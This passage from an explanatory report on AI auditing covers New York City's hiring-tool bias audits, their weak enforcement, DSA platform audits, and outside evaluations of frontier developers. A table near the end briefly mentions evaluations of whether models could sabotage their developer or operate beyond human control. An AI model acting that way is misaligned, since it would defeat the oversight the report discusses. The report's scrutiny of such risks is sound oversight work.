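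This ratio is a much clearer criterion than anything in the DSA's rules on systemic risk, and two competent auditors with the same data should get the same result. But the law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.60 and keep using the tool, although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool selects people who can do the job, and the required calculation leaves out age and disability.

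Small groups make the ratio unreliable. If a tool gives every applicant a 30 per cent chance of selection and only 10 Black women apply, it will select two or fewer of them 38 per cent of the time. Their ratio could then be 0.67 or lower without any bias. The city's rules let auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, which gives larger samples but can hide a problem at one employer.

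### Few published audits and weak enforcement

*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), the main study of compliance, reports that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (5 per cent) and the required notices to candidates from 13. The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law by not posting a report. Some may not have used such a tool, and others may have decided that people made the real decisions, in which case the law doesn't apply. Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and an outsider can't tell why a report is missing.

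The 18 published reports are also a poor guide to how much bias there is in hiring tools, because an employer with a bad result has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law doesn't cover it.

In 2024, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in AI auditing and heard that lobbying had narrowed the definition of a covered tool until most companies considered theirs exempt. Auditors also had great difficulty getting data from employers and from the companies that sell the tools. In sustainability assurance, a client that withholds evidence risks a qualified conclusion, whereas a New York employer that didn't want to cooperate could skip the audit with little risk that anyone would notice.

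New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026). The city department in charge relied on complaints and received only two in that time. Candidates can hardly complain about a tool if nobody has told them an employer is using it.

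*NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the comptroller's staff also looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, whereas the department had found one. This suggests that the department missed problems even at companies it had checked, though fewer than 17 companies may be involved because one company can account for several instances. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city has promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. The next few years should show whether checks that don't depend on complaints lead more employers to publish audits.

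### How often the auditor is an outsider

Both laws require an outside auditor, but people also use "AI audit" for work without one. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) screened 4,259 documents for *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* and selected 58 on audits of how the parts of an AI system work together, or how the system fits into its surroundings. Such an audit might check whether hospital staff use a diagnostic tool's recommendations properly.

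Only 26 of the 58 documents call anyone involved an "auditor", and most of those don't explain the auditor's position or qualifications. In 27 documents, the system's own developers take part in the audit, and 38 describe several roles sharing responsibility for it. It is often unclear who leads the work or is responsible for the result. By contrast, Davis and colleagues say that comparable audits in aerospace require independent outside auditors as standard.

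The review can't show how often commercial AI audits are independent, because about two-thirds of its documents propose or develop a method instead of applying an existing one, and its search ended in 2024. Developers may have good reasons to take part in audits, since they understand the system best. But readers can't assume that an outsider carried out the "audit" of a hospital's AI system.

### Published outside work on frontier developers

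Google, Meta and X have had DSA audits of their platforms, but these don't cover the safety of frontier models. Audits under the Illinois Act don't begin until 2028, and the White House accord's signatories have until the end of 2026 to hire an auditor. Outsiders' published work on frontier developers has been narrower, as three examples from 2025 show.

| Outside work | Scope and access | Published result |
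|---|---|---|
| Schellman's certification of Anthropic under ISO 42001, January 2025 | The company's AI management system | A certificate, without detailed findings |
| METR's assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5, August 2025 | Whether the model could speed up AI research dangerously, operate beyond human control or sabotage its developer; METR had the model before release, its written reasoning and some of OpenAI's internal information | Catastrophic harm through these routes was unlikely |
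| METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report, October 2025 | Anthropic's own argument that its Claude Opus 4 model posed little risk of sabotage | METR agreed that the risk was very low but disputed some of the reasoning |

METR's review of the sabotage report most resembles an assurance engagement, because a company made a claim and an outsider published a conclusion on it. The GPT-5 assessment contained much more detail than a certificate, and METR explained which of OpenAI's statements it had relied on. But OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication, which METR disclosed.

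The assessors now working inside OpenAI should produce more detailed evidence, but Apollo's four months there run into 2027. Commenting on Anthropic's similar pledge, Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that placing evaluators alongside employees is "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Chiodo made the same point, saying that auditors who join the staff for drinks on Fridays then find it hard to criticise their friends. The factory audits, in which returning auditors reported slightly fewer violations, somewhat support this concern.

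### Old problems and new ones

The DSA audits repeated several weaknesses of sustainability assurance. Clients influenced the criteria, auditors concentrated on procedures, and a platform could replace an auditor that had criticised it. The large accounting firms were also cautious about wording and liability, as they usually are. Researchers who studied the first DSA reports often couldn't tell what evidence supported a conclusion, much like readers of a limited assurance report that gives little detail about the work done.

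However, DSA auditors gave negative opinions more often than auditors did in the first year of the EU's sustainability reports, when they seem to have approved nearly everything. One reason is that the DSA requires an audit of every obligation that applies to a platform, so platforms can't choose only the parts they expect to pass. Another may be that a negative opinion does a platform little harm when most of its competitors have one too. An auditor can then criticise its client over late notices without much risk of losing the work. X's change of auditor suggests that criticism on a more sensitive subject may be riskier, but it is a single case.

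Employers in New York could avoid the audit altogether by deciding that the law didn't apply to them, which was a more basic problem than poor audits. Sustainability laws mostly use turnover and staff numbers to determine which companies they cover, and these are harder to dispute. The Illinois Act's thresholds for revenue and computing power are closer to that model.

Nobody yet knows how often the DSA auditors' positive conclusions were wrong. Researchers may be able to find out, because rules in force since October 2025 let approved academics request internal platform data to study systemic risks. If they find that a recommender system promotes self-harm videos to children, they can check what the auditor concluded about that platform in the same year.
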